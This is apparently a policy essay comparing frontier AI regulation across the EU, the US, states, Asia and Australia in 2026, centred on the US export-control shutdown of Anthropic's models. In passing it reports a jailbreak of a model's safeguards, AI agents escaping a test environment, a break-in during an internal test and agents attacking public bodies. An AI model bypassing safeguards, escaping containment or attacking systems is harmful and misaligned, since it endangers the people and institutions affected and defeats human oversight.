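Pragmatists can fairly cite the episode as a case of legislators writing detailed rules before they understood the failure. But waiting would not have produced a better result, because without the Act the Commission would have had no AI regulator that could send the requests. According to LawAI, American state laws on incident reporting arguably don't cover the breach either.

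Küsters suggests clarifying the reporting duty through the code of practice or official guidance, and points out that aviation authorities investigate accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. Guidance would be quick, but it can't create a duty that the statute excludes. Starting the reporting duty during training would be a firmer solution. The Act's threshold is already based on the number of operations used in training, so a developer knows when its model crosses it, and only a handful of companies would have to report.

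The EU had just missed a chance to do this. On 8 July, the day OpenAI's agents got back onto the internet, it signed the Omnibus without changing the research exemption. The Omnibus took eight months to go from proposal to law, even on a fast track. An amendment proposed in January 2027 and passed at the same pace would become law around September, after developers had tested several more models.

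## The United States: from light touch to case-by-case control

On 12 June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two frontier models, seven weeks before the EU gained the power to order such a model off the market. Congress had passed no statute on frontier AI, and the administration had promised for almost a year and a half to keep government out of the industry's way.

### Regulation as an obstacle

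President Trump revoked President Biden's AI order in January 2025 and then treated AI rules mainly as something to remove. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind a Biden rule restricting exports of advanced chips and model weights, on the grounds that the rule "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. An action plan called "Winning the Race" came out later that year. In December Trump signed an order against state AI laws. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes the order as an attempt to win the AI race by pre-empting or penalising burdensome state rules.

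Officials began to reconsider in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with alarming hacking abilities. In May Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the White House was studying a security review before release and compared it to the approval of new drugs. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but postponed the ceremony because he worried that the policy could weaken America's technological lead. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he signed an order on 2 June and that it was not immediately clear how much it differed from the one he had declined to sign.

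### Executive Order 14409

The order, which the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets out in full, told several agencies to design a voluntary scheme within 60 days. It works in three steps:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
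2. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
3. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, to get the model early.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, though news reports often described them as a review before public release. It sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model to themselves. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order doesn't define a trusted partner. The article argues that the largest developers might like this arrangement because they would help write the rules on who gets the best models first.

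The test also covers only hacking, so a model that is only mediocre at hacking but could help somebody make a pathogen would fall outside the scheme.

In his order, Trump expressly declined to authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The administration relies on this wording when it says that it does not license AI. Trump could hardly have made the scheme compulsory, since he cited no statute that would have allowed him to do so.

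### Eighteen days in June

Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an export licence for a particular transaction. Officials had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. This one required a licence before any foreign national, including those inside the United States and those working for Anthropic, could use Mythos 5 or its public version, Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

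The trouble reportedly started when security researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives two accounts of what happened next. In one, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the technique could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

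Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. According to the statement, it had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

Nobody has published enough evidence to show who was right. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation. When pressed on whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he said another part of the department was responsible for assessment, according to S&P Global (2026).

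On 26 June a second letter allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos 5 and restored access for Anthropic's foreign staff. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments (The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Customers began to regain access the next day.

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. According to RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news", and the company said it didn't believe such a process "should become the long-term default". Officials cleared a broad launch about twelve days later.

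The agencies reportedly finished the voluntary scheme in early August, but the administration did not publish it. It was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders didn't know, including which models the scheme covered. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release details.

### Is this licensing?

Conner had already argued in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did. Officials decide which models need review, who gets them first and when the public may have them. A developer can refuse, but it has seen what happened to Anthropic.

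The Center for American Progress is a left-leaning think tank and a fierce critic of Trump, but people with very different politics reached the same conclusion. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, complained that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", including the administration. Its author had predicted when Trump signed the order that it would become an involuntary system of preapproval.

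Kessler also weakened the denial somewhat. Asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, he replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the path in the order. That threat makes the scheme voluntary only in a fairly technical sense.

In practice, then, developers needed permission in the summer of 2026, at least for models that were very good at hacking. It is harder to judge whether they have needed it since, because the rules are secret. The next question is how this system compares with a lawful one, such as the licensing of medicines or aircraft.

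| | Executive Order 14409 | Export control letter |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory basis | None cited for reviewing models | Export law, but its application to remote access is disputed |
| Published criteria | No, the test is classified and the scheme unpublished | No |
| Deadline | 30 days for government access, none for the partner stage | None |
| Reasons | Not required | No specific details, according to Anthropic |
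| Appeal | Creates no enforceable rights | A few narrow claims in court |

It does badly on all five. It also lacks the protection that licence holders usually take for granted. An airline with a certified aircraft can expect to keep flying it until somebody identifies a defect. Anthropic had let the US government test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but still lost the model. According to CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, the shutdown came less than 24 hours after Amazon's complaint.

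### What the law allowed, and what a court could review

The letter relied on two provisions. One lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Both provisions are much narrower than the ban, which also covers ordinary users in countries such as Canada.

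A more basic difficulty is that using a chatbot may not be an export at all. Model weights are the easiest thing to fit into export law, but Anthropic's weights stayed on its own servers, and customers only sent questions and received answers. The export control bureau said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export, and those opinions were still on its website in June, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if they already covered it.

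One possible answer from the government is that access might leak the technology itself, because a foreign laboratory can train its own model on a better model's outputs, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this is enough, because the export rules don't restrict giving a foreigner in the United States the compiled version of a program, even though a patient engineer can work back from it to the source code.

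Rozenshtein suggests the other answer. Export law covers information that people need to develop or use controlled items, so if some hacking tools are controlled items, a model's instructions for building one might be covered too. This argument is more promising, but it would justify controlling only dangerous answers, while the letter controlled the models themselves, including harmless output such as recipes. Rozenshtein thinks a blanket ban could still be defensible if Anthropic's filters didn't work, but the two sides disagreed about whether they did.

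The authority was plausible enough that Anthropic obeyed, but it looks too weak to support a permanent system of review.

A court might never rule against an export control, because the U.S. Code exempts the export control law from most of the Administrative Procedure Act. Officials therefore don't have to consult the public before making a rule, and companies lose the usual way to ask a judge to strike down an arbitrary decision. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or went beyond what the statute allows, but the second claim rarely succeeds. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared it to a "Hail Mary pass". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Sharing for Purposes of Judicial Review* (2020) also lets officials show classified evidence to the judge in secret.

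A judge could therefore decide whether access counts as an export, but would find it much harder to decide whether the jailbreak was dangerous enough to justify a shutdown, the more important question for safety.

An Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June. It argued among other things that Congress must clearly authorise decisions of such economic importance, a doctrine that had helped to defeat Trump's emergency tariffs in February. The government lifted the controls a week later, which gave it a good argument that there was nothing left for the court to stop. (Anthropic had done better in March against the Pentagon's blacklist, but there it could show that officials were punishing it for its public criticism.)

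### The case that it worked

One can reasonably defend what the administration did. Officials acted within a day of being warned about a model that might help people attack computer systems. Anthropic made security commitments, selected defenders of critical infrastructure regained access to Mythos 5 after two weeks, and everyone else regained access to Fable 5 in less than three. A Commerce Department spokesman told Fortune (2026) that officials had "worked diligently" to safeguard security while keeping America in the lead. By contrast, the EU's AI Office, which has statutory authority, was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic in December.

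A short pause is also easy to reverse, unlike a successful attack on a power grid. If officials really couldn't tell how serious the jailbreak was, it may have been reasonable to accept a few weeks offline while they found out.

But we don't know what they found out. If Anthropic was right that GPT-5.5 could do the same things, the shutdown removed very little danger, because attackers could use GPT-5.5 instead. The law was also poorly suited to the purpose. Officials wanted a software fix but had to use a law about foreigners, and as a result American security teams lost the model too. The free-market R Street Institute quotes a security researcher who called this an "own goal".

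The harm extended well beyond Anthropic. Legion told the court that losing access was making its business less viable. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, fears that customers who can lose an American model overnight will prefer a slightly worse Chinese one. That may be an exaggeration for a single 18-day shutdown, but the risk would be serious if shutdowns became frequent.

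The speed also depended on the two companies cooperating and running their models on their own servers. The letter would have achieved little if Anthropic had published the weights.

### What it means for the two positions

Pragmatists want governments to apply existing law first, and the US government did so in June 2026. But existing law gave it a power broad enough to switch off a model worldwide, with hardly any conditions on its use. People who oppose a frontier statute because it would burden developers should compare it with this existing power, rather than assume that officials would otherwise leave a frightening model alone.

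The government intervened before anybody had shown serious harm, as supporters of precaution wanted. But the intervention had the same defect as the Wingspread version of precaution, because Anthropic had to satisfy officials without knowing what standard of proof they would accept. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* noted that safety advocates had long wanted the government to be able to stop dangerous releases, but called this "the worst version" of a licensing regime. Outsiders could not tell whether the motive was safety or the administration's feud with Anthropic.

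Rasser proposes a statute that would keep the speed and add limits. An independent agency would review each frontier model for 30 days before release, mostly in parallel with the developer's own tests. In an emergency, it would have 72 hours to check a specific claim and could then issue a temporary order. The order would lapse unless the agency got independent confirmation and published written findings within 30 days. A narrow jailbreak might require only a patch and closer monitoring, while a model that posed an acute threat could come off the market.

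An order under this system could last longer than the actual shutdown. But Anthropic would have known what it was accused of, and the agency could have tried another measure before cutting off every customer worldwide.

### State laws

States have gone about it differently, with published duties and mild penalties.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers and sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation.

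New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same revenue threshold. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

Illinois' SB 315 is similar and also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits should make the published frameworks more credible, since developers now largely assess themselves.

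The fines are tiny relative to a large developer's revenue. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion, roughly Anthropic's rate last spring, earns $1 million in about 26 minutes. The laws probably have more effect through publicity and by giving claimants a written promise to cite against a company in court. None of them would have settled the argument over Fable, because they require developers to disclose and report but don't create a system for approving releases.

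### Attempts to override the states

In an order of December 2025, Trump complained about a "patchwork" of state laws. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from those with burdensome AI laws. A president can't cancel a state statute by order, but Congress can, as can an agency using powers that Congress gave it. So Trump also directed White House advisers to work on a federal bill that would override state AI laws. Morrison Foerster (2025) notes that, after opposition in Congress, including from Republicans, the final order put limits on that request that an earlier draft had lacked.

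The Senate had already rejected a moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025, and Executive Order 14409 doesn't mention pre-emption (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is reasonable in general, because a small firm selling a hiring tool in thirty states could face thirty definitions of bias. The complaint is much weaker for frontier safety, where only a few very large companies have to comply and the three laws are similar. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours in an emergency, will meet the deadlines in both California and New York. Pre-emption would make more sense if Congress first passed a federal law that was at least as protective.

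### The bills in Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who is behind it | Main differences |
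|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for models' unintended actions against third parties; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

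The MONITOR Act is the closest to ordinary licensing. It would put the burden on the developer before release, and supporters of precaution who worry mainly about products should prefer it. But approval before release would come too late for a case like the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during an internal test.

The SAFE AI Act deals better with that danger, because an evaluator working inside the laboratory could see a test going wrong. Its liability rule would also help a company if someone else's AI agents broke into its servers, because the company might not have to prove carelessness. However, most of the measures would start 18 months after the bill passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028, and the government would have to rely on the June powers until then.

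The FRONTIER Act is the easiest for a pragmatist to accept because it leaves developers free to choose their methods. But a regulator that can block a model without binding standards would need another way to tell companies in advance what counts as dangerous. Otherwise the Act could lead to the same complaint that was made about June, even though the regulator would have a better legal basis for blocking models.

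All three would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, which sent the letter to Anthropic. This is convenient because the department already houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has carried out more than 40 evaluations. But the regulator could then answer to a commerce secretary who has other matters to negotiate with the same companies. To guard against this, Rasser proposes fixed terms for the agency's leaders, protected funding and compulsory written findings.

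The agency would also need much more money. Rasser puts the center's staff at roughly 30 and its total funding since 2024 at about $30 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that a properly equipped version would cost $84 million a year.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any system for licensing the publication of model weights should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech. Without those protections, a regulator that could quietly refuse permission to publish would invite years of litigation.

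### An industry-funded regulator

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body modelled on FINRA, the stockbrokers' private regulator. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous hacking, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first but later required for releasing a model in the United States. Three days after he published the plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, developed with Bessent's involvement.

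An industry-funded body is attractive because the industry has the money and the people. It wouldn't have to ask Congress for a budget every year. Unlike Hadfield's private regulators, it would have no competitors, so developers couldn't shop around for a lenient regulator.

One concern is that Google DeepMind would be helping to pay for its own examiner. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares this to the credit-rating agencies before 2008. FINRA requires public members to outnumber industry members on its board, but public members can also develop conflicts of interest. The article recommends that AI companies pay for shared testing equipment, but not for deciding what "safe" means.

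Some of the other problems have no parallel in finance. A report on how to make a model write cyber weapons would be a national security secret, unlike a stockbroker's accounts. A body with early access to every frontier model would be among the world's most attractive targets for spies. There is also no settled science of testing models, and a certificate may mean little after the developer changes the model. Allies would also have doubts about accepting safety standards from a body funded by American companies.

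The plan also depends on Congress more than its voluntary start suggests. A federal statute requires most stockbrokers to join FINRA, so they can't ignore it. An AI body could test models by agreement, but a developer whose model failed could leave, and the government would again have to request cooperation or send another letter.

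## Mixed strategies in Asia and Australia

Japan's national AI law relies on cooperation, as would a standards body that American developers could leave. South Korea imposes binding safety duties on frontier developers but has postponed the fines. Most governments similarly combine early duties with existing law. The table compares six of them.

| | Legal basis | Main duties | Sanctions | Frontier models | Economic aim |
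|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | AI promotion law (2025) | Cooperate with government policy | Official guidance, public naming | No special duties, but law under review | Become the "most AI-friendly country" |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act (in force 2026) | Explain and supervise high-impact AI | Up to 30 million won, deferred | Safety duties above 10²⁶ training operations | Catch up with the leaders |
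| India | Existing law, guidelines (2025) | Obey existing law, label synthetic media | Those in existing law | No special duties | Put innovation before restraint |
| Singapore | Existing law, voluntary frameworks | Follow sector rules, test voluntarily | Those in existing law | Voluntary testing | Triple its AI specialists to 15,000 |
| Australia | Existing law, National AI Plan (2025) | Obey existing law | Those in existing law | Law on risk assessment and incident reports in preparation | Attract AI investment |
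| China | Binding rules on particular services | Assess and file public services, label output | Warnings, fines, suspension | Same filing rules as other public services | Spread AI through the whole economy |

### Japan: a law without fines

Japan's parliament passed its AI law on 28 May 2025. The law sets out policies and principles, with few of the detailed prohibitions in the EU's AI Act, according to White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law*. The law also created a headquarters, chaired by the prime minister, that includes every cabinet minister. Companies are supposed to cooperate with government policy, but the law sets no fines for those that don't.

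Under Article 16 of Japan's AI Promotion Act, the government can investigate, give a company guidance and, if necessary, publish its name, as Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* explains. The government deliberately left penalties out of the law. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* describes the law as a response to low AI adoption and investment in Japan.

Publishing a company's name could work quite well against a Tokyo bank, which sells to households and needs good relations with its regulators. It is less of a threat to a foreign developer whose customers mostly live elsewhere, even though that developer may be the only company able to fix the model.

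A year later, *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) committed ministers to running Article 16 inquiries "in a more agile manner" and to keeping the AI law under review, because "highly capable frontier AI" was making the risks more serious. Ministers also want Japan's AI Safety Institute to hire more technical staff and evaluate frontier models for threats to national security. The institute will have the same trouble as its British counterpart if developers can refuse it access.

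The plan's goal is still to make Japan the most AI-friendly country in the world. According to the plan, however, Japan's gap with faster-growing countries in AI use and private investment had widened by 2025. This is weak evidence of the law's effect, since the law had been in force for only a few months of that year, but it suggests that burdensome AI rules were not what had been holding Japan back.

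### South Korea: duties now, fines later

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and has separate duties for powerful models and for sensitive uses.

The duties for powerful models apply above 10²⁶ training operations, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). California uses the same threshold. Developers above it must identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life and have a system for handling safety incidents. These duties are in Article 32, and a model that also has a sensitive use must meet the duties for that use as well, according to Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*.

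The second set covers "high-impact" AI in fields such as hiring, lending, health care and drinking water. Companies must be able to explain the system's results, protect users, keep a person in charge and document what they did. They must also determine whether they are covered. The lawyer Lee Keun-woo, in a column published as 정 (2026), *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*, explains that this depends first on the field and then on how far the AI decides the outcome. Software that corrects typing errors in CVs is clearly not high-impact, but software that ranks the applicants probably is, even if a manager signs off every ranking.

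The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion earns in about half a minute. The ministry is generally not imposing fines for at least the first year. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, reports that the ministry has also postponed investigations, except in cases of serious harm such as deaths or human-rights violations.

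Deferring the investigations probably matters more than deferring the fines. Officials would have learned from inspections without penalties where companies were struggling and which duties were pointless. Instead, they have a help desk, which had received 461 online queries by late September, 212 of them about the transparency duties (조 (2026), *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*).

IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite* argues that the government set out to neutralise its own law, and quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". That fairly describes the sanctions in 2026 but somewhat understates the law as a whole, because the duties already apply and the ministry can order a company to correct or suspend a service.

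The grace period is due to end in January 2027, but in December the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, asked for more time, saying the government still hadn't settled the detailed criteria for high-impact AI. 김 (2026), in *경총 "AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야"…중소·스타트업도 "준비 안 됐다"*, also cites a survey presented in January, in which only 2% of 101 start-ups had a compliance plan and were preparing. The EU delayed its high-risk rules for much the same reason. That is a good reason for one delay, but companies will have little incentive to prepare if the government extends the deadline whenever they are unready.

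The law also has a gap that could affect rejected borrowers. At a seminar in November, the lawyer Kang Ji-won described a bank that builds its own AI to screen loan applications. The bank could argue that it provides customers with loans, not AI, so it is not an AI business under the Act and needn't tell applicants that software assessed them. Kang said the wording allows this reading, but did not say the reading was correct (김 (2026), *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*).

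After passing a general law, South Korea adopted something close to regulatory pragmatism. Members of its parliament had proposed 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous four-year term. On 6 November 2026 the national AI strategy committee responded with a set of principles, under which ministries should amend existing laws before writing new ones, and clarify existing duties before adding to them (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). The main exceptions are defence, which the Basic Act doesn't cover, and fields such as data centres where a new law would help industry. The committee also wants quick legislation if misuse of AI has created an actual danger to life or basic rights that existing law can't handle.

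The government might never have proposed Article 32 under that last principle, because the article covers models that have not harmed anyone. In August, ten legislators led by Kim Sung-won of the opposition People Power Party took the opposite approach and proposed letting the state designate and manage models that threaten national security or public safety (안 (2026), *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*).

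### India and Singapore: existing law with strict exceptions

India's technology ministry published AI governance guidelines in November 2025. They recommended against a general AI law for now, on the grounds that existing statutes on information technology, data protection and consumer rights already cover many of the risks. One of their seven principles is "innovation over restraint", which means preferring responsible innovation to caution when other things are equal. This is a weak form of the innovation principle because that condition is often not met.

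Three months later, in February 2026, the government used one of those existing statutes to require online platforms to label realistic AI-generated media. Platforms must also remove unlawful content within three hours of an official order, down from 36 hours. A platform that doesn't comply can lose its legal immunity for what users post.

A pragmatist could defend the labelling duty because deepfakes had already hurt people and it fills a specific gap. The three-hour limit is harder to defend, and it shows that a country without an AI statute can still have harsh AI rules. It leaves a platform almost no time to check whether an order is lawful, so the safe course is to delete whatever officials complain about.

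Singapore relies on voluntary frameworks, including one for generative AI from 2024 and one for AI agents from January 2026. The government also supports free testing software, AI Verify and Project Moonshot. A bank can use these tools to check its chatbot and show customers the results, but it doesn't need approval for the chatbot before launching it. Sector regulators add their own guidance, and the Monetary Authority of Singapore consulted in November 2025 on how banks and insurers should manage AI risks.

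Singapore also regulates particular dangers strictly. In 2024 its parliament banned realistic deepfakes of candidates during election campaigns, and a social media company that ignores an order to take one down can be fined up to S$1 million. But neither India nor Singapore had a binding rule requiring frontier developers to test whether their models can attack a power station. Voluntary testing helps with careful developers, but they would probably have tested anyway.

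### Australia: dropping the guardrails, then reaching for one

In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI, including risk management, testing, human oversight, record-keeping and a way for people to challenge decisions. The guardrails would have covered high-risk uses and general-purpose models, which the government included because it reasoned that nobody can list everything such a model might do. Ministers considered amending existing regulatory regimes one by one, passing a framework law, or passing a single AI Act (AI Policy Observatory's *all country summaries*).

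The Australian government chose none of these options. Its National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 left established laws as "the foundation for addressing and mitigating AI-related risks" (quoted in IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap*). MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan* lists privacy, consumer protection, workplace and online safety law among them. The government also set aside A$29.9 million for an AI Safety Institute (MLex's *Australia won't get standalone AI laws, government confirms* (2025)).

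Australia put mandatory AI guardrails on hold when it released its national AI plan. *Australia's national AI plan has just been released* (Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall, 2025) called this "a major reversal" and connected it with the plan's economic goals. *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan* (Johnson, 2025) reported that business had got what it wanted.

Existing law has had some success against individual offenders, roughly as pragmatists expect. In September 2025 an Australian federal court ordered a man to pay A$343,500 for posting deepfake sexual images of women. The online safety regulator had brought the case under a 2021 statute.

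The approach lasted less than a year for frontier models. By November 2026 Australia was pursuing legislation to require risk assessments and incident reports, according to *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (김, 2026). By then American companies' AI agents had reportedly attacked Australian public bodies, which may have helped change ministers' minds. If the law passes, Australia will first revive the part of its 2024 proposal that covers the most powerful models, while discrimination law will continue to cover biased hiring tools. These priorities are nearly the reverse of the EU's and fit the argument for precaution better.

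### Do small countries have to choose light rules?

The usual argument is that small countries have little bargaining power, because a developer loses little by giving up a country with few customers. A small country that makes demands may therefore have to do without the best models. British ministers reason this way when they warn against making American systems harder to get.

Population doesn't predict how strictly these six countries regulate AI. South Korea, with about 52 million people, has binding duties for frontier developers. Japan has more than twice as many people but no fines, and India, with over 1.4 billion, has no AI statute. Singapore, by far the smallest, has light rules for models but heavy penalties for election deepfakes.

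Six countries are too few to settle the matter, and South Korea is an imperfect counterexample because it has not yet tested whether developers would accept real enforcement. But the argument about bargaining power also depends on what a country asks for. A developer that already writes incident reports for California and the EU could send one to Australia with little extra work, and developers don't need another calculation to apply South Korea's threshold. A small country would take a much bigger risk by demanding its own approval before every release, or tests that no other government required. It can probably risk strict rules as long as they resemble those of a bigger market.

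A country's position in the AI race may matter more than its size. South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, argued in September that slowing down is different for a country that is still catching up than for one that leads (박 (2026), *배경훈 부총리 "AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지"*). He wanted to speed up development while adding safeguards that work. His argument is a reasonable objection to a unilateral pause, but a poor one to testing a model for hacking skills, which would delay a Korean developer by weeks at most and wouldn't delay anyone who only uses the model.

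### China: strict about outputs

China probably does more than any other country to control AI products before the public can use them. It has separate binding rules for recommendation algorithms (2022), deepfakes and similar media (2023), generative AI services (2023) and labels on AI-generated content (2025). It promotes AI just as energetically, and in August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a target for AI agents and AI-enabled devices to exceed 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

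China's 2023 measures on generative AI require a company to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities if its public service could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers most general chatbots, and developers wait for the filing to go through before launching. By March 2025, 346 services had completed the process. In the first stage of a 2025 enforcement campaign against AI misuse, officials dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and removed about 960,000 pieces of content.

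In form, China's approach is more precautionary than anything the EU requires of frontier models. The developer carries the burden of proof before release, even if no one has shown that its chatbot does harm. If precaution meant only official control before release, China would be the most cautious of the six.

A technical standard from 2024 sets out what the developer has to prove. It lists 31 kinds of risk, including subversion of the state, discrimination, and breaches of privacy and intellectual property. The developer must write at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse 95% of them.

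A model that refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests could do very well on such a test even if it can also find and exploit unknown flaws in a power station's software. The test measures the model's answers to the public, not what a skilled attacker could do with it. A 95% refusal rate would also be a poor safeguard against a catastrophe, because an attacker can keep rephrasing the question until the model answers.

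China's 2023 measures on generative AI exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. The measures would therefore not cover an agent that breaks out of a laboratory's test environment, and the EU's reporting duty may not cover it either. The filing requirement also does little about published weights, which several leading Chinese developers release. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filters on the company's website and can train it to stop refusing harmful requests.

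A government can therefore control AI outputs strictly while taking few precautions against catastrophic risk. The rules do offer some protection against ordinary harms, since a chatbot that has met them is less likely to insult an ethnic minority or reveal somebody's private data. But they also suppress lawful speech, which a government worried only about catastrophic risks, such as pathogens or threats to power stations, would have no reason to do.

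The best counterargument is that China has built a regulatory system it could use to address catastrophic risks. Its officials know which AI services are open to the public, can demand test results and can stop a launch. The British government still lacks most of those powers. There are also signs that China is interested in these risks. Under the 2024 standard, developers should pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, though the standard sets no pass mark for these risks. A national framework from September 2025 covers loss of control and weapons misuse at greater length, but only as guidance.

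To use the filing system for this purpose, officials would have to add tests for dangerous abilities, run them with the filters switched off, and apply them to models that a company keeps in the laboratory or whose weights it plans to publish. They would also need people who can judge whether a model could attack a power station, a skill that censors are not trained in.

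## How countries compete for AI investment through their rules

Japan wants to be the world's most AI-friendly country, and Australia shelved its guardrails in a plan meant to attract investment. Both are examples of regulatory competition, in which governments shape their rules to attract or keep firms, capital or talent.

Competition between countries can weaken or strengthen their rules. In a race to the bottom, each government relaxes its rules because others have, until all of them have weaker rules than they would have chosen together. In a race to the top, governments tighten their rules because strict rules attract business. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee hopes for something similar. It thinks Britain could lead the world in exporting AI assurance, the business of testing and certifying other people's systems. Buyers would presumably trust a certificate more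 if it came from a country with serious rules.

A company engages in regulatory arbitrage when it arranges its affairs so that a laxer law applies, without otherwise changing its business. For example, a developer might train a model in Virginia to avoid British copyright law and then sell it in Leeds.

Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread abroad when companies that want to sell in the EU also follow them elsewhere. After the EU required phones to have a standard charging socket, Apple changed the iPhone everywhere because making two versions would have been inconvenient. The effect is weaker when a company can easily vary its product by country. For example, a chatbot can show a warning label only to Europeans. But a developer usually trains a model once, so if an EU rule requires it to remove a dangerous ability, customers in Brazil will probably get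 the safer model too.

A race to the bottom is more likely when a rule depends on where a model is trained than when it depends on where the model is sold. A developer can escape British copyright law by training elsewhere, but it can't avoid the AI Act that way, because the Act covers any model sold in the EU. The only real threat the developer can make is to keep its product out of the EU.

### What governments offer

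| Lever | Example | Whom it attracts |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright exception for training | Japan has allowed most copying for data analysis, including by companies, since 2019 | Developers |
| Planning and energy zones | Britain's AI Growth Zones promise faster planning decisions and grid connections | Data centre builders |
| Special legal status for foreign data | A Saudi draft law of 2025 would let data centres hold foreign customers' data under foreign law | Governments and companies that worry about local courts |
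| Liability limits | A US Senate bill of 2025, the RISE Act, would protect developers from some lawsuits if they publish details of their models | Developers that sell to doctors, lawyers and other professionals |
| Promise not to legislate | The Carolina Principles, which the United States put to the G20 in 2026 | Developers and their investors |

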